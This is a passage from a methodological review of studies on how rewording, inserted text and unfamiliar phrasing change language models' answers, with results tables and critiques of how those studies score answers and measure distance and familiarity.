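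SQuAD and AMEGA also give less precise scores, because Kostić and colleagues used only 1,000 questions from SQuAD and 135 from AMEGA, compared with about 16,000 from MMLU. They compared the original ranking with the ranking on a single rewritten version, whereas Lunardi and colleagues used the median of 1,000 versions, which largely cancels out the effects of unusually good or bad paraphrases.

The teams also set different standards for stability. A tau of 0.93 would look stable alongside Lunardi and colleagues' results, but Kostić and colleagues required the whole 95% confidence interval to be above 0.9, and the interval for synonyms on SQuAD started at 0.83.

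### Levels of inserted text and levels of rewriting

A few studies increase the amount of change to a prompt step by step. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant sentences into school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The five levels were one sentence, two, three, as many as the problem already had, and twice that many. At each level, they tested sentences without numbers, such as one about a man who runs for exercise, and sentences with numbers, taken from other GSM8K problems.

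The table shows accuracy for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google.

| Inserted sentences | o3, no numbers | o3, numbers | Gemma-2-2B, no numbers | Gemma-2-2B, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.41% | 97.41% | 63.53% | 63.53% |
| 1 | 97.04% | 95.74% | 55.42% | 47.46% |
| 2 | 96.89% | 95.22% | 53.15% | 38.89% |
| 3 | 96.82% | 95.15% | 50.03% | 33.21% |
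| Same number as in the problem | 96.82% | 94.39% | 45.19% | 26.23% |
| Twice as many | 96.74% | 93.93% | 39.58% | 11.98% |

Sun and colleagues describe the decline as linear or roughly linear for most models. But the levels aren't evenly spaced, because the last two depend on the length of the problem. Where single sentences can be compared, both models in the table lost more to the first than to any later one, so the loss per sentence was not constant. With numbers, Gemma-2-2B lost 16.1 points to the first sentence, 8.6 to the second and 5.7 to the third. o3 lost almost as much to the first sentence (1.67 points) as to all the later ones together (1.81 points).

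Inserting text differs from rewording because every word of the original problem remains, though each inserted sentence could count as a transformation, since the correct answer doesn't change. The experiment measures whether a model can ignore material it doesn't need, rather than whether it understands the same request in another form. In one example, o3 correctly worked out that Scotland has 44 unmanned ruined castles, then also calculated the price of some furniture and counted some paintball guns because the inserted sentences mentioned them.

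The comparison between the two kinds of sentence still helps separate possible causes of error. The sentences without numbers were about as long as the sentences in the original problems but did much less harm than those with numbers, so length alone can't explain the losses. Unlike a sentence about jogging, a sentence with a number gives the model something to calculate with.

In *When is Routing Meaningful?*, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) reworded prompts at several levels and measured the consistency of routers rather than the correctness of answers. A router decides which of several language models should handle a request. If it sends "Write a function" to one model and "Create a function" to another, it is inconsistent, even if both models answer correctly.

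A language model generated the variants from a separate instruction for each level.

| Level | What the instruction asked for | Whether the meaning stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Characters | Typing errors, such as swapped, missing or wrong letters | Yes, as long as the words are recognisable |
| 2. Words | Synonyms, misspelled words or missing minor words | Intended, but depends on the synonyms |
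| 3. Syntax | A different sentence structure | Intended, but an example loses a key word |
| 4. Paraphrase | A rewrite in a different voice, style or tone | Intended |
| 5. Rambling | Unrelated text before or after the request | Yes, if the request itself survives |

In the faulty example at level 3, a question about easing the pain of a sore throat with a natural substance became one about "the pain of a sore", which is a different complaint.

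In one test, a router based on a language model chose among 11 models for each request. It chose the same model for the variant as for the original in about 59% of cases at the paraphrase level and 62% at the syntax level, with the other three levels in between. Choosing at random would give about 9%. The results for the other routers also varied little across the five levels.

This flat pattern doesn't show that distance is harmless, because the levels don't form a scale of distance. The team rewrote the original separately for each level, so a level 4 variant doesn't contain the changes from levels 1 to 3. If we count transformations, a level 5 variant can be closer to the original than a level 4 variant. In one level 5 variant, the only changes are the added sentence "The sky is blue today" and a label for the question, while the level 4 variant of the same request is almost entirely reworded.

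A router's choice of model is also only weakly related to whether the final answer is right. If two models are equally good at a task, switching between them does not reduce accuracy.

### Reasoning models and minimal edits

The step-by-step results for rewritten formulas suggested that reasoning models may be less sensitive to form. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested this for ordinary language on two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and three non-reasoning models. GPT-4o made up to 17 types of small edits, from typing errors to passive sentences and Singaporean English. The team discarded versions with too many changed characters. People checked the rest and corrected the expected answer where an edit had changed it.

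The study's main score is the share of items on which a model's result changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For finding names, where an answer can be partly right, the score is the average size of the change. The table shows the score averaged over all types of edit.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2.9% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
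| Working out who a pronoun refers to | 12.7% | 9.7% | 10.7% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Following detailed instructions | 10.8% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 8.8% | 12.3% |
| Finding and classifying names in a text | 7.5% | 6.7% | 6.4% | 9.3% | 13.0% |

The two reasoning models were the most stable on mathematics and the least stable on finding names. On the other two tasks, GPT-5 did well and DeepSeek-R1 was unremarkable. Reasoning may help most when a model can restate a problem in a standard form before solving it, as with the rewritten formulas, and there is less to restate when the task is to find names in a sentence.

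Changing sentences from active to passive affected results on the pronoun questions more than on the mathematics problems. The edit changed GPT-5's result on 9.5% of the pronoun questions and GPT-4o's on 26.3%, compared with only 1% and 2% on the mathematics problems. The order in which a sentence mentions people helps show whom a pronoun refers to, but it rarely matters in a calculation.

The score counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy fell. It also includes variation between runs, which may explain part of DeepSeek-R1's 13% on finding names, where even simple edits such as misspellings gave high scores.

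Otmakhova and colleagues also tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the mathematics problems. The average score fell from 10.8% for the model with 8 billion parameters to 4.2% at 70 billion, then rose to 5.5% at 405 billion. Each type of edit had about 100 items, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Telling GPT-5 that someone had edited the text, and how, didn't consistently make it more stable.

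### Ignoring a change that matters

A model can also be too stable. If a user changes "the largest" to "the smallest" and the model gives the same answer, it has made a serious mistake that experiments using only semantically equivalent variants would not detect.

In *FLUKE*'s mathematics and instruction-following tasks, edits involving negation affected models most. They changed the result on 7% of mathematics problems for GPT-5, 9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15–18% for the other three models. On instruction-following, they changed 22–24% of results for all five. Many of these edits changed the correct reply, and Otmakhova and colleagues think the models sometimes relied on a memorized version of the problem. The score alone doesn't establish this, since a model could also process the "not" correctly and then make a mistake on the harder problem.

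*Small Edits, Big Consequences* describes a more direct test using 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a website where people practise for job interviews. The researchers swapped a word such as "max" for "min", up to ten times per problem, then ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problem. A program that still passed had usually solved the original problem rather than the edited one.

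With the original function name in the prompt, 46% of the programs still passed the old tests. This figure covers problems with one to ten swaps, and by the tenth swap the pass rate was below 30% for most models, so the share of programs that ignored a single swap must have been higher than 46%.

Replacing the function's descriptive name with a neutral one lowered the pass rate to 34%. A name such as `maxProfit` identifies a well-known problem and may outweigh a changed word in the description. The researchers found further evidence of this when they deleted most of a description. About 85% of programs still passed with the original name, compared with about 65% without it.

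Reasoning models were no better at detecting the swaps. On prompts with neutral names, their programs passed the old tests slightly more often than those of comparable models, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers had no tests for the edited problems, so a program that failed the old tests may not have solved the new problem either. The models also failed to solve between 8% and 15% of the original problems. The share of programs that correctly followed the edits could therefore be well below the 54% that failed the old tests.

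When the experiment replaced ordinary words with jargon, the pass rate fell by 25–35 points at the first step and then changed slowly, settling at around 50% after six to eight steps. These results don't necessarily show that reliability falls with distance from the original prompt. The researchers had asked for edits that would make the old solutions fail, so a lower pass rate may mean that a model followed the edited prompt closely. Some edits also made little sense. One problem asked for the number of segments in a string, defined as unbroken runs of "non-space characters". After several edits, these became "non-space morphemes" (morphemes are the smallest meaningful parts of words). Every model still counted runs of characters, which is arguably the most helpful interpretation.

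Sun and colleagues removed the final sentence of each GSM8K problem, which normally contains the question. The models still gave the original answer in 20–37% of cases, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. In many problems, though, the missing question is easy to guess. If a man buys a house, repairs it and its value goes up, the obvious thing to calculate is his profit.

An experiment on syntactic distance could include both rewordings that preserve the correct answer and rewordings with one further edit that changes it. It could then test whether a model wrongly changes its answer for the first kind or wrongly keeps it for the second.

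### Errors in marking the answers

Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. A template is the text around a question, including the instruction and the option labels, so the questions didn't change.

The team marked the answers in two ways. The first used fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, a program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options. For some open questions, it counted the words an answer shared with the correct one, so "Fifty years" got only half the credit when the expected answer was "50 years". In the second, a language model read the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, then judged whether the reply was right.

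Fixed rules for extracting answers can fail when a template changes how a model begins its reply. One template required answers to start with "I have chosen option". A model that follows this instruction will give a high probability to "I" as its first token, and the probabilities of the option letters at that point may be only weakly related to the option it eventually chooses.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% under the fixed rule, depending on the template. The standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. Rankings of four open models were also much more consistent across templates under the judge, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On competition mathematics, where the fixed rule could recognise equal formulas written in different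 ways, its results were about as stable as the judge's, so the problem is crude marking rather than automatic marking in general.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from how replies were marked, but their own check shows that some of it was real. Human annotators marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. A model was either right under every template or wrong under every template on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. As in Faghih and colleagues' study, individual answers changed even though average scores were stable.

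The objection applies most directly to Mizrahi and colleagues' work. They also varied the instruction, and on the BIG-bench tasks they accepted only replies that matched the expected text exactly. Some of the changes in ranking may have come from models giving correct answers in an unexpected form.

The marking method is less of a problem for Lunardi and colleagues' results. They marked each model by its most probable first token, which could explain why several weak models scored no better than guessing. But they used the same template for the original questions and the paraphrases, so a model that had trouble with the required format should have had trouble with both. The marking therefore doesn't easily explain why most models did better on the original wording. It doesn't easily explain Kostić and colleagues' results on MMLU either, where the more serious doubt is whether the synonyms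 changed the questions' meaning.

SQuAD is different, because Kostić and colleagues marked the same answers in three ways. The table averages their published losses over the 23 models.

| How the answers were marked | Loss with synonyms | Loss with changed grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the correct answer | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| Word overlap | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| Similarity of meaning | 1.8 points | 1.7 points |

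Synonyms lower scores less when the marking is more tolerant. Some of this is expected, since a similarity score gives partial credit to answers that are nearly right. But the gap between the losses from synonyms and from grammatical changes also almost disappears, so the greater harm from synonyms on this benchmark may largely reflect how models phrased their answers. On AMEGA, where a language model did the marking, 9 of the 23 models still had a statistically significant drop in score with synonyms.

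A related error could affect Sun and colleagues' experiment. In the reply about Scottish castles, the correct answer of 44 comes first and the number of paintball guns comes last. A program that looked only for the last number would mark the reply wrong, and inserting sentences with numbers would make such replies more common.

The objection doesn't apply to Huot and colleagues' results, which depend only on which model the router chose. It also doesn't apply to the swapped-word test in *Small Edits* or to Sarker and colleagues' rewritten formulas, because both teams checked how the programs behaved when run.

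## Searches for the nearest wording that makes a model fail

Paul and colleagues started from the description of a programming task, tested variants in order of increasing distance from it, and stopped at the first one that made the model fail. They treat the distance to that variant as a measure of the model's robustness to rewording. Most of the experiments on formulas, code and questions instead set the amount of rewriting in advance and then measured how often models failed.

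### Minimal distance to failure and maximal safe distance

In this study, a model fails on a variant if its program for the variant behaves differently from its program for the original description. The minimal distance to failure is the distance from the original to the closest variant on which the model fails.

A variant is safe if the model succeeds on it and on every variant closer to the original. The maximal safe distance is the distance to the furthest safe variant. An invented example with five variants shows how the two distances can differ.

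| Variant | Distance from the original | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Success |
| B | 2 | Success |
| C | 4 | Success |
| D | 7 | Failure |
| E | 8 | Success |

The minimal distance to failure is 7. The maximal safe distance is 4, because E lies beyond a failure and so doesn't count. No variant lies between 4 and 7, so we can't narrow the range. Such gaps can remain in text because a sentence has no version halfway between one word and another. With images, an experimenter can change a pixel's brightness by very small amounts, so the two distances practically coincide.

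The two distances can also be equal in text. If E were at distance 7 instead of 8, it would be safe because no failure is closer than 7, and both distances would then be 7.

### The search algorithm

For each task, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Generate variants by replacing words in the description with similar words.
2. Calculate each variant's distance from the original and sort the variants from nearest to furthest, with ties in random order.
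3. Ask the model to write a program for the original description.
4. Ask it to write a program for the nearest variant and compare the two programs. If they behave the same way, move on to the next variant.
5. Stop at the first failure. Record its distance and the distance of the last success before it.
6. If the model succeeds on every variant, generate more and continue.

In the example above, the algorithm would record 7 and 4 and never test E. The model's scores are the averages of the two recorded distances over all tasks.

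To compare two programs, the tool EvoSuite generates tests based on each one, and both programs then run all the tests. A single difference in output counts as a failure.

Paul and colleagues prove that the first failure found is the nearest one if the generated set contains every permitted variant up to that distance. Their sets of about 236 variants were probably too small to meet this condition. Descriptions of their textbook tasks average about 17 words, and a 17-word description has 3,400 variants with two words replaced if every word has five substitutes.

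The two scores differ by about 5% on average, and Paul and colleagues conclude that the error in their results is below 5%. But the gap measures only how closely the tested variants are spaced around the first failure. If the model in the example also failed on an untested variant at distance 3, the true minimal distance to failure would be 3, but the algorithm would still record 7 and 4.

### Results for four code-writing models

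The experiment used 900 Java tasks, 600 from textbooks and 300 from real-world programming. The team drew them at random from *ScenEval* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024), a benchmark built from textbooks, a tutorial website and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The team tested Codex, Llama 2, Falcon and Gemini Pro 1.0. Codex dates from 2021 and the others from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform.

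The team repeated the search with each of its ten measures of distance or similarity. The table shows four of these measures and, for each, the range of averages across the four models. A query is one request to the model.

| Measure used to sort the variants | Words replaced at the first failure | Queries per task |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning, scored by a neural network | 2.03–2.73 | 13.6–14.8 |
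| Embedding distance | 2.03–2.73 | 13.8–14.9 |
| Edit distance in characters | 2.03 | 15.4–16.6 |
| Edit distance in words | 1.09–1.42 | 13.9–15.0 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that replacing two or three words is enough, on average, to make a model write an incorrect program. This holds for nine of the ten measures. The tenth, edit distance in words, gives a lower figure because it ranks all the one-word variants first, so the search reaches a two-word variant only if the model writes a correct program for every one-word variant.

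On more complex tasks, models failed at wordings closer to the original. The team measured complexity by the number of independent paths through a reference solution, which rises with each decision the program has to make. Across six levels of complexity, the correlation between complexity and the embedding distance at the first failure was about −0.98 for every model. Models also tended to fail sooner on advanced topics, such as programs that do several things at once, than on simple work with lists and text.

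The measures differed in how well they separated the models. Of the 60 comparisons (six pairs of models on ten measures), 12 were statistically significant. Three were Gemini Pro's leads on the neural network's scores, and eight were between Codex and Falcon. Measured in characters, Codex's first failures came only about a quarter of a character later than Falcon's.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The average embedding distance at the first failure is 0.531 for Gemini Pro and 0.402 for Llama 2, a difference of 0.129. In the significance test for the same pair, the average difference is only 0.029 and is not significant. The two differences should be equal if both calculations used the same 900 tasks. The test included only tasks with valid scores for both models, which may explain the mismatch, but the paper doesn't report how many tasks that left. The ranking of the models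 is therefore uncertain.

### Whether the new words keep the meaning

The substitutes came from GloVe, a word embedding that places words close together if they tend to appear in similar contexts. Such words are often related in meaning but not necessarily synonyms. The four nearest neighbours of "program" were "programs", "project", "funding" and "programme", and those of "character" included "protagonist" and "portrayed". One variant with four replaced words reads "Publish a Java program to replace one specified portrayed made another character".

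Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, counted how many of a word's 30 nearest neighbours are real synonyms, using a version of GloVe that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense the sentence required. About one was a synonym in a different sense, one or two were other forms of the same word, and 27 were none of these. Paul and colleagues took only the five nearest neighbours, which are probably better substitutes than the nearest 30.

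Replacing a word with its opposite is a particular danger in programming tasks. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu explain in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) that embeddings of this kind tend to place opposites such as "formal" and "informal" close together, because they occur in similar contexts. If a substitution changed "ascending" to "descending" in a sorting prompt, the algorithm would record a failure when the model correctly sorted the list in descending order.

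Paul and colleagues deliberately allow unsuitable words, arguing that people also choose words badly and a coding tool should handle such prompts. This is reasonable to test, but few people would write "portrayed made" by accident. A failure on such a prompt also doesn't show that the model is sensitive to wording, since a careful human programmer might not know what code to write either.

Many of the failures a search finds can come from word swaps that change the text's meaning or break its grammar. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two programs that look for synonym swaps that cause a language model to make errors, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. When they tightened the checks on meaning and grammar to match human judgments, the programs' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

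Having a language model write the variants gives better results. In *SPARK* (2026), three of the researchers read 500 programming prompts that a language model had rewritten and judged that 96.4% kept their meaning. But a search that stops at the first failure is unusually sensitive to the other 3.6%, because one such variant can be enough to end it. At that rate, a search through 14 variants has a 40% chance of including at least one that changes the meaning.

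### A constant chance of failure

Even if every variant kept the original meaning, the results would not show that models become less reliable with distance. Suppose each query has a 7% chance of producing a program that behaves differently, however close the variant is to the original. The average search would then end after about 14 queries (1/0.07). This is close to the averages in the study, which lie between 13 and 17 for all four models and all ten measures. The algorithm would still record a distance for every first failure, even though distance did not affect the chance of failure.

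The similarity of these averages is a reason to doubt that variants close to the original are much safer. If they were, a measure that sorted variants well would lead to longer searches than one that sorted them badly. Sorting by edit distance in words and by similarity of meaning produced quite different orders, as the numbers of replaced words show, but the searches were about equally long.

A single failure rate for all tasks doesn't fit the data, however. The number of queries would then have a standard deviation of about 14, while the published margins of error imply about 28 if they cover all 900 tasks. Differences between tasks could explain the larger spread without any effect of distance. For example, if the chance of failure per query were 20% on four-fifths of the tasks and 2% on the rest, the average search would take 14 queries, with a standard deviation of about 29.

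The distance at which a search first finds a failure also depends on how many variants are close to the original. If each variant has a 7% chance of causing a failure, a search through 5 one-word variants finds a failure 30% of the time, and a search through 50 finds one 97% of the time. A long description has more words to replace, so a model could appear less robust on it even if each variant were equally likely to succeed.

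Variation between runs could produce a constant chance of failure like this. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent each of 829 programming problems to GPT-3.5 five times without changing a word. At the default temperature of 1, for 48–76% of the problems, depending on the benchmark, no test produced the same output from all five programs. At temperature 0, this was still true of 18–44%. The tasks and models were different, so we can't apply these rates to the Java experiment, but they show that programs can easily differ without any rewording.

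Variation between runs could also explain the result on complexity. If a model's programs vary more on harder tasks, searches on those tasks will end sooner, however far the reworded prompt is from the original.

### Separating distance from chance

The simplest control is to send the unchanged prompt repeatedly, compare each resulting program with the first, and count the queries until a program behaves differently. If this also took about 14 queries, the rewording would have had no visible effect. Paul and colleagues report no such control.

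Running each variant repeatedly would also help. If a variant fails only once in ten runs, the failure is probably bad luck, but if it fails in all ten, the model can't handle its wording. The original prompt needs repeated runs too, because if a single run happens to produce an unusual program, nearly every variant will look like a failure.

To find out whether failures become more common with distance, an experimenter has to test a fixed number of variants at each distance and continue after the first failure. With 20 variants at each of five distances, this takes 100 queries per task, while a search that stops at the first failure takes about 14. But the experimenter can sort the same 100 results by each of the ten measures of distance, which would otherwise need ten separate searches and about 140 queries.

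Testing every variant would also reveal which ones improve the model's output. In *perturber* (2026), a study of small edits to school science questions, swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers on each model but left accuracy almost the same. Paul and colleagues' algorithm would count a corrected program as a failure and stop searching. Comparing every program with the benchmark's reference solution would separate improvements from errors.

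In a small test of fixed distances, Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 descriptions of patients so that about 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 60% of the tokens changed, then asked Llama-3.1-8B the same medical questions about each version. From the smallest distance to the largest, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a clinic visit. Each increase is only eight patients in a hundred, so chance could explain part of it, but these results are better evidence for an effect of distance than the position of a first failure is.

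In a separate test, the team compared edits to the patient's gender or the style of the text with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers by more than they varied between runs. But in 12 of those 14, the edit had no detectable effect beyond that of a paraphrase matched as closely as possible for the number of changed tokens. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for some of the 12.

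## Evidence on whether unfamiliar form explains the errors

Variants further from the original prompt are usually also less familiar to the model, so even counting every failure at every distance would not show that the steps themselves cause the errors. According to the familiarity hypothesis, a variant fails because its form was rare in training, regardless of how many steps separate it from the original.

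The temperature conversion formula, F = 9×C/5 + 32, can show how the two explanations differ. Suppose a prompt states the formula and asks which temperature is the same number in Fahrenheit and Celsius. The answer is −40, and it stays −40 for each of these variants.

| | Common form | Rare form |
|---|---|---|
| Near (one step) | 9×C/5 + 32 = F | F + C = 9×C/5 + 32 + C |
| Far (four steps) | C = 5×(F − 32)/9 | 7×(9×C/5 + 32 + C) − F = 7×(F + C) − F |

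Subtracting 32, multiplying by 5, dividing by 9 and swapping the sides gives C = 5×(F − 32)/9, which is four steps from the original but appears in many textbooks. A model would do worse on both formulas in the bottom row if only distance mattered, and on both in the right-hand column if only familiarity mattered. The most useful comparison is between the textbook formula for C and the one-step variant with an extra C on each side, because the two hypotheses give opposite predictions about which is harder.

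Both rare formulas also contain terms that the model has to cancel, so the extra algebra could explain a poor result on them as well as their rarity could. Writing the original formula as ψ = 9×κ/5 + 32 would make it rare without adding algebra.

### How researchers estimate familiarity

Companies rarely publish the text they train their models on, so researchers have to estimate how familiar a prompt is. They usually use the probability that the model assigns to the text, often expressed as perplexity. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines perplexity as the exponentiated average negative log-likelihood, which is calculated by averaging the negative natural logarithm of each token's probability and raising e to that average.

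Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a short prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average is 1.04, so the perplexity is about 2.8. If a rarer word with a probability of 0.01 replaces the third token and the other probabilities stay the same, the average rises to 2.02 and the perplexity to 7.5. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.5 equally likely tokens.

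Perplexity also depends on things other than familiarity. Among a set of short passages in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a passage full of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual context had the highest. A variant can therefore have a high perplexity because it is short or has a varied vocabulary.

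Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, measured how well perplexity indicates what a model has seen. The developers of two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, published their training text, and a search tool called infini-gram counts exact copies of any sentence in it. Nik Khah took 747 sentences from the middle of six novels and compared how well a model from each family predicted them. If seeing a sentence more often makes it easier to predict, the model whose training text contains more copies should predict it better. Within each novel, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in average negative log probability was only −0.08 for the models with about 7 billion parameters, so the difference in copies accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

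Nik Khah also replaced one word in a sentence with a near-synonym. The original was easier for the model to predict in over 90% of pairs, by about the same margin whether the training text contained it once or a hundred times. A rise in perplexity after a synonym swap therefore mostly reflects how well the new word fits the sentence, not whether the model memorized the original. Sentences with more than about 1,000 copies in the training text may be an exception, but these are famous lines, so other influences are hard to rule out. The result doesn't refute the familiarity hypothesis, which concerns kinds of wording rather than exact sentences.

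Word frequency is simpler to calculate and needs no access to the model. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) uses the geometric mean of the frequencies of a sentence's words. This ignores word order, so a strange arrangement of common words gets a high score. The formula x + b = a^b + b, for example, contains only common symbols. Counting phrases partly accounts for order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) counts runs of up to five words in the models' own training text. However, a sentence can have an unusual overall structure even if every five-word run in it is common.

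Searching the training text for the whole prompt avoids these approximations but usually finds nothing. A different quotation mark is enough to prevent an exact match, and Nik Khah notes that a 140-word paragraph typically has no matches even when the book is certainly in the corpus. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) searched the training text of Meta's model OPT for 108 prompts and found only 9. One corpus also can't easily substitute for another. For the sentences from novels, the rank correlation between the number of copies in OLMo-2's training text and in Pythia's was just 0.15.

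### Whether models do better on familiar wording

Gonen and colleagues tested the models OPT and Bloom with at least about 100 wordings of the prompt for each task. When sorting news articles by topic, the largest OPT model was right 40.9% of the time with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% of the time with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

The table shows the rank correlation between a prompt's perplexity and OPT's accuracy. A negative number means that OPT was more accurate with prompts that were more predictable to it.

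| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.81 |
| Encyclopedia topics | −0.42 |
| Emotions in short texts | −0.32 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.18 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | −0.02 |
| Film reviews | +0.20 |
| Offensive tweets | +0.23 |

Predictable prompts helped a lot on some tasks and slightly hurt on others. Prompt length doesn't explain the pattern, since its correlation with performance was weak and almost never statistically significant. But the wordings may also differ in meaning, which could account for part of the 30-point gap. Every prompt ended with a list of possible labels. A question with the phrase "the most accurate label" makes it clear that the answer should come from that list, whereas a model could answer "What is this piece of news regarding?" with a summary.

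Wahle and colleagues looked for the same effect without using perplexity. They searched FineWeb, a public collection of 350 billion tokens of web text, for the closest passage to each original instruction and to each of its 26 rewordings. They found no evidence that closer matches explained why some rewordings worked better. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. FineWeb may differ from the models' training text, and most prompts had no close match in it, so the search had little chance of detecting an effect.

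Lu and colleagues compared common and rare wordings more directly. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ten times in simpler, more common words and ten times in more complex, less common words. They kept the versions with the highest and lowest word frequency. Three annotators then compared both versions with the original, and the team kept only the 738 of 1,319 problems for which all three were sure that the meaning was the same. The team also made pairs for a set of common-sense questions.

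| Model | Mathematics, rare words | Mathematics, common words | Common sense, rare words | Common sense, common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% | 70.4% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 88.8% | 75.3% | 77.0% |

All three models did better with common words than with rare ones, by about 8 points on mathematics and 2 on common sense. Length can't explain the difference on mathematics, because both versions averaged about 25 words. Lu and colleagues also report that the models solved the common-word version of every problem they had solved in rare words. This is surprising, because even an unchanged prompt usually leads to a few different answers from run to run.

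However, the rare versions also scored as harder to read, at grade 6.4 on a standard readability formula compared with grade 4.4 for the common ones. The rare versions are probably also further from the originals, which already use simple words, so this experiment can't separate familiarity from distance either. A third version that replaced just as many words with equally common ones would help.

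For translation, the team compared 144 pairs whose sentences had equally deep parse trees, to prevent differences in grammatical complexity from affecting the results. Common wording still scored 4.8 points higher on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. Some of this gap could come from the scoring method, because a faithful translation of rare words may use rare words that the reference lacks. But a score designed to capture meaning was also higher for common wording in all 37 languages it covers for DeepSeek-V3.

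### Traces of training in what models find hard

Experiments that separate rare wording from difficulty would be more convincing. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that a model trained to predict the next word should do better when the task, the correct answer or the input is probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

One of their tasks was a cipher that moves each letter 13 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable. The probability of the input mattered less. When encoding sentences, GPT-4 got 21% of the probable ones right and 11% of the improbable ones. On three other tasks, including reversing a list of words, the input's probability had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4's performance.

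For rewritten prompts, the weaker effect is the relevant one. Rewriting changes the input but leaves the correct answer the same, so the answer's probability can't explain why a model gets the original right and the variant wrong. (Code is a partial exception, because many different programs are correct and the model may write a less common one for an unusual formula.)

McCoy and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of random three-digit numbers, written in four ways.

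| How the prompt wrote the numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digits (285) | 46% |
| Lowercase words | 39% |
| Capital letters | 35% |
| Alternating capitals (tWo HuNdReD...) | 17% |

All four versions used the same numbers, and the different spellings add no arithmetic. The model is also unlikely to have memorised the products of random three-digit numbers. Only the result for alternating capitals differed significantly from the others. Rare form is a good explanation for this difference, though alternating capitals probably also split words into more tokens, which the model has to piece together.

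A familiar context can also help. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. But familiarity with temperature conversion doesn't explain why they also improved when the prompt began with the uninformative sentence "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input".

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. o1 did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks also returned when the team made some tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort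 words that all began with the same letter.

o1 formed 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter acronyms correctly, but used far more tokens on the second-letter ones. Reasoning models may likewise use more tokens on a rewritten prompt even when they answer it correctly, so tests of newer models on rewritten prompts could count tokens as well as errors.

#### Grammar that signals a subject

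To show that training causes such effects, an experimenter has to control the training data. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) did this with grammatical patterns in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a city is in or which genre a book belongs to, and wrote all facts of the same type using the same sequence of parts of speech. They then trained three sizes of OLMo-2 further on 21,606 of these sentences.

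The team reworded facts, or put them in the sentence pattern used for another subject, and tested whether the models could still complete them. For example, they stated a city's country in the pattern used for genres. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions of the smallest and largest models.

| Wording | 1B, own pattern | 1B, another subject's pattern | 13B, own pattern | 13B, another subject's pattern |
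|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with new grammar | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

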